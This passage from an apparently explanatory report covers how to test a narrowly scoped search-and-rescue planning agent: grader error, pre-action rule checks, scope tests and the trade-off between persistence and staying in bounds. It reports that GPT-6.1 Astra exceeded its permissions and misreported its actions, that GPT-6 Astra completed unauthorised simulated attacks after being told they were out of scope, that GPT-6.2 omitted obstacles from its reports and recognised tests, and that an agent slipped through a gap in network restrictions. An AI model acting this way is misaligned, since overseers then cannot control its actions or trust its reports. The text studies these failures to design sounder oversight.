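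The right measure depends on how much freedom the agent has. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact order of tool calls when the workflow is fixed. The same check would penalise an open-ended agent for taking a sound but unexpected route, so the tester should check milestones and the final state instead. This preserves some of the benefit of generalisation, because the agent can still choose how to reach the result.

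Rules for good judgement are harder to write, and expert review of every step is slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as a grader. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark with expert labels on which no grader did well across all types of task. They also cite work in which graders' verdicts changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. They consider such graders better suited to exploring results than to certifying a system.

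Even a fairly good grader distorts the count. Suppose that 2% of the planner's runs contain a serious error. The grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs, so it flags 6.5% in total. If experts have labelled enough runs to establish the 80% and the 5%, the tester can recover the true rate:

(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

The correction is sensitive to the grader's false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the same 6.5% would imply a true rate of only about 0.7%. The tester should have experts recheck the grader whenever the planner, the grader or the type of search changes.

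### Checking rules before an action

The study's third claim about specifying an agent is that software can check its most consequential actions against explicit rules before they happen. The check happens where the model's output becomes a command to a tool. For example, if the planner tries to send a crew a message that no coordinator has approved, the software blocks it.

Richard and colleagues describe one design with two stages. Before release, engineers define what the agent may do and verify this policy, mathematically where possible. During use, the software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy, which is quick. This resembles the X-62A's safety system, in which simpler software enforced limits that engineers understood, so that a broad learned agent could fly.

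The method works best for properties that people can state exactly, such as which files the planner may open. Mission goals in ordinary language are much less precise. A program cannot check "Search the most promising area", so the study's proofs cover only the boundaries of the envelope.

That leaves a large gap for systems that only advise. If the planner recommends the wrong hillside and the coordinator agrees, every action is permitted and approved, but the walker is still missing. The coordinator's approval is a safeguard only if the coordinator sometimes rejects a recommendation for good reasons. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when people stop paying attention, and they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. A tester could also insert some plainly bad suggestions into training searches and count how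 many the coordinator catches.

### Does a written role bind the system?

An approval to "suggest the next search area" does not physically prevent the planner from doing anything else. The developer can include those words in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. The authority should therefore make staying within the authorised scope a test criterion, separate from doing the task well.

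*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a release planned for October 2026 after internal tests. The model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

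GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, had seemed to do well at staying within its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond that scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives AISI's figures.

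| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI: completed an unauthorised simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. They measure different things, and part of the reversal may be due to skill, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. AISI tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. But in some runs it continued after being told explicitly that anything unlisted was out of scope. OpenAI also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. A model that stays in scope in one kind of work can evidently leave it in another, so the rescue service can't assume that the 0%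 result from OpenAI's test applies to the planner.

GPT-6.1 was a new version of a model that had passed its maker's scope test, so the episode also supports repeating such tests after every update. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

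Those omissions matter in a bounded role because a supervisor often has only the agent's own account of what it did. If the invented planner couldn't open the drone's log and didn't say so, the coordinator would assume the planner's advice took the log into account. Singapore AISI recommends measuring whether an agent's claims match its actions. The tester can do this by making a source unavailable in some runs and comparing the planner's report with the harness's log.

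### Balancing scope against persistence

An agent that stops at every difficulty stays within scope but is of little use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within limits. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still let it push through obstacles.

A scope test should therefore include some tasks that the agent can't complete within its permissions and others that it can complete if it persists. Two versions of the invented planner might perform like this.

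| Version | Leaves scope on impossible tasks | Gives up on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 30% |
| Persistent | 6% | 8% |

A program that checks the planner's actions could make the persistent version acceptable. If it blocks 95% of forbidden actions and the planner tries once, a forbidden action gets through in 0.3% of impossible tasks. But a persistent planner may try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts would raise the figure to 2.4%. The software should therefore end the run and alert a person after the first blocked action, which keeps the figure at 0.3%. Both the model's behaviour and the external check need testing, because barriers can fail. Digital Trends, for example, describes an OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

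### What tight limits cost

The argument for a narrow role is that it lets testing produce meaningful evidence. The planner can read only four sources, cannot send messages and keeps its notes for only one search, so every search starts from the state that the tester examined. The tester can therefore say what a set of 299 independent simulated searches represents. If the planner could read any website and keep its notes all season, the tester could run just as many searches but would struggle to say what they represented.

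The same limits remove much of the reason for buying an agent. A planner with four fixed sources won't find the hut warden's post about a washed-out bridge. If it forgets everything after each search, it can't learn that walkers who miss a certain path junction usually end up in the same gully. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that losing earlier reasoning can greatly reduce performance even within a single task, since Astra did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning. With enough limits, an ordinary program that ranks search areas might do the job as well.

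The service can recover some of the value by having people approve what the agent learns. At the end of each month, the planner could propose additions to a shared file of local knowledge, each with the search record that supports it. A coordinator would accept or reject them, and the tester would rerun the regression set with the new file before anyone used it. Knowledge of the gully would then become part of the tested system within weeks. For new sources, the planner could ask the coordinator to open a page that isn't on its list, and at the next approval the service could add the pages the planner requests most often. Both arrangements take staff time, and neither helps when the missing fact comes up during a search at night and nobody is free to check it.
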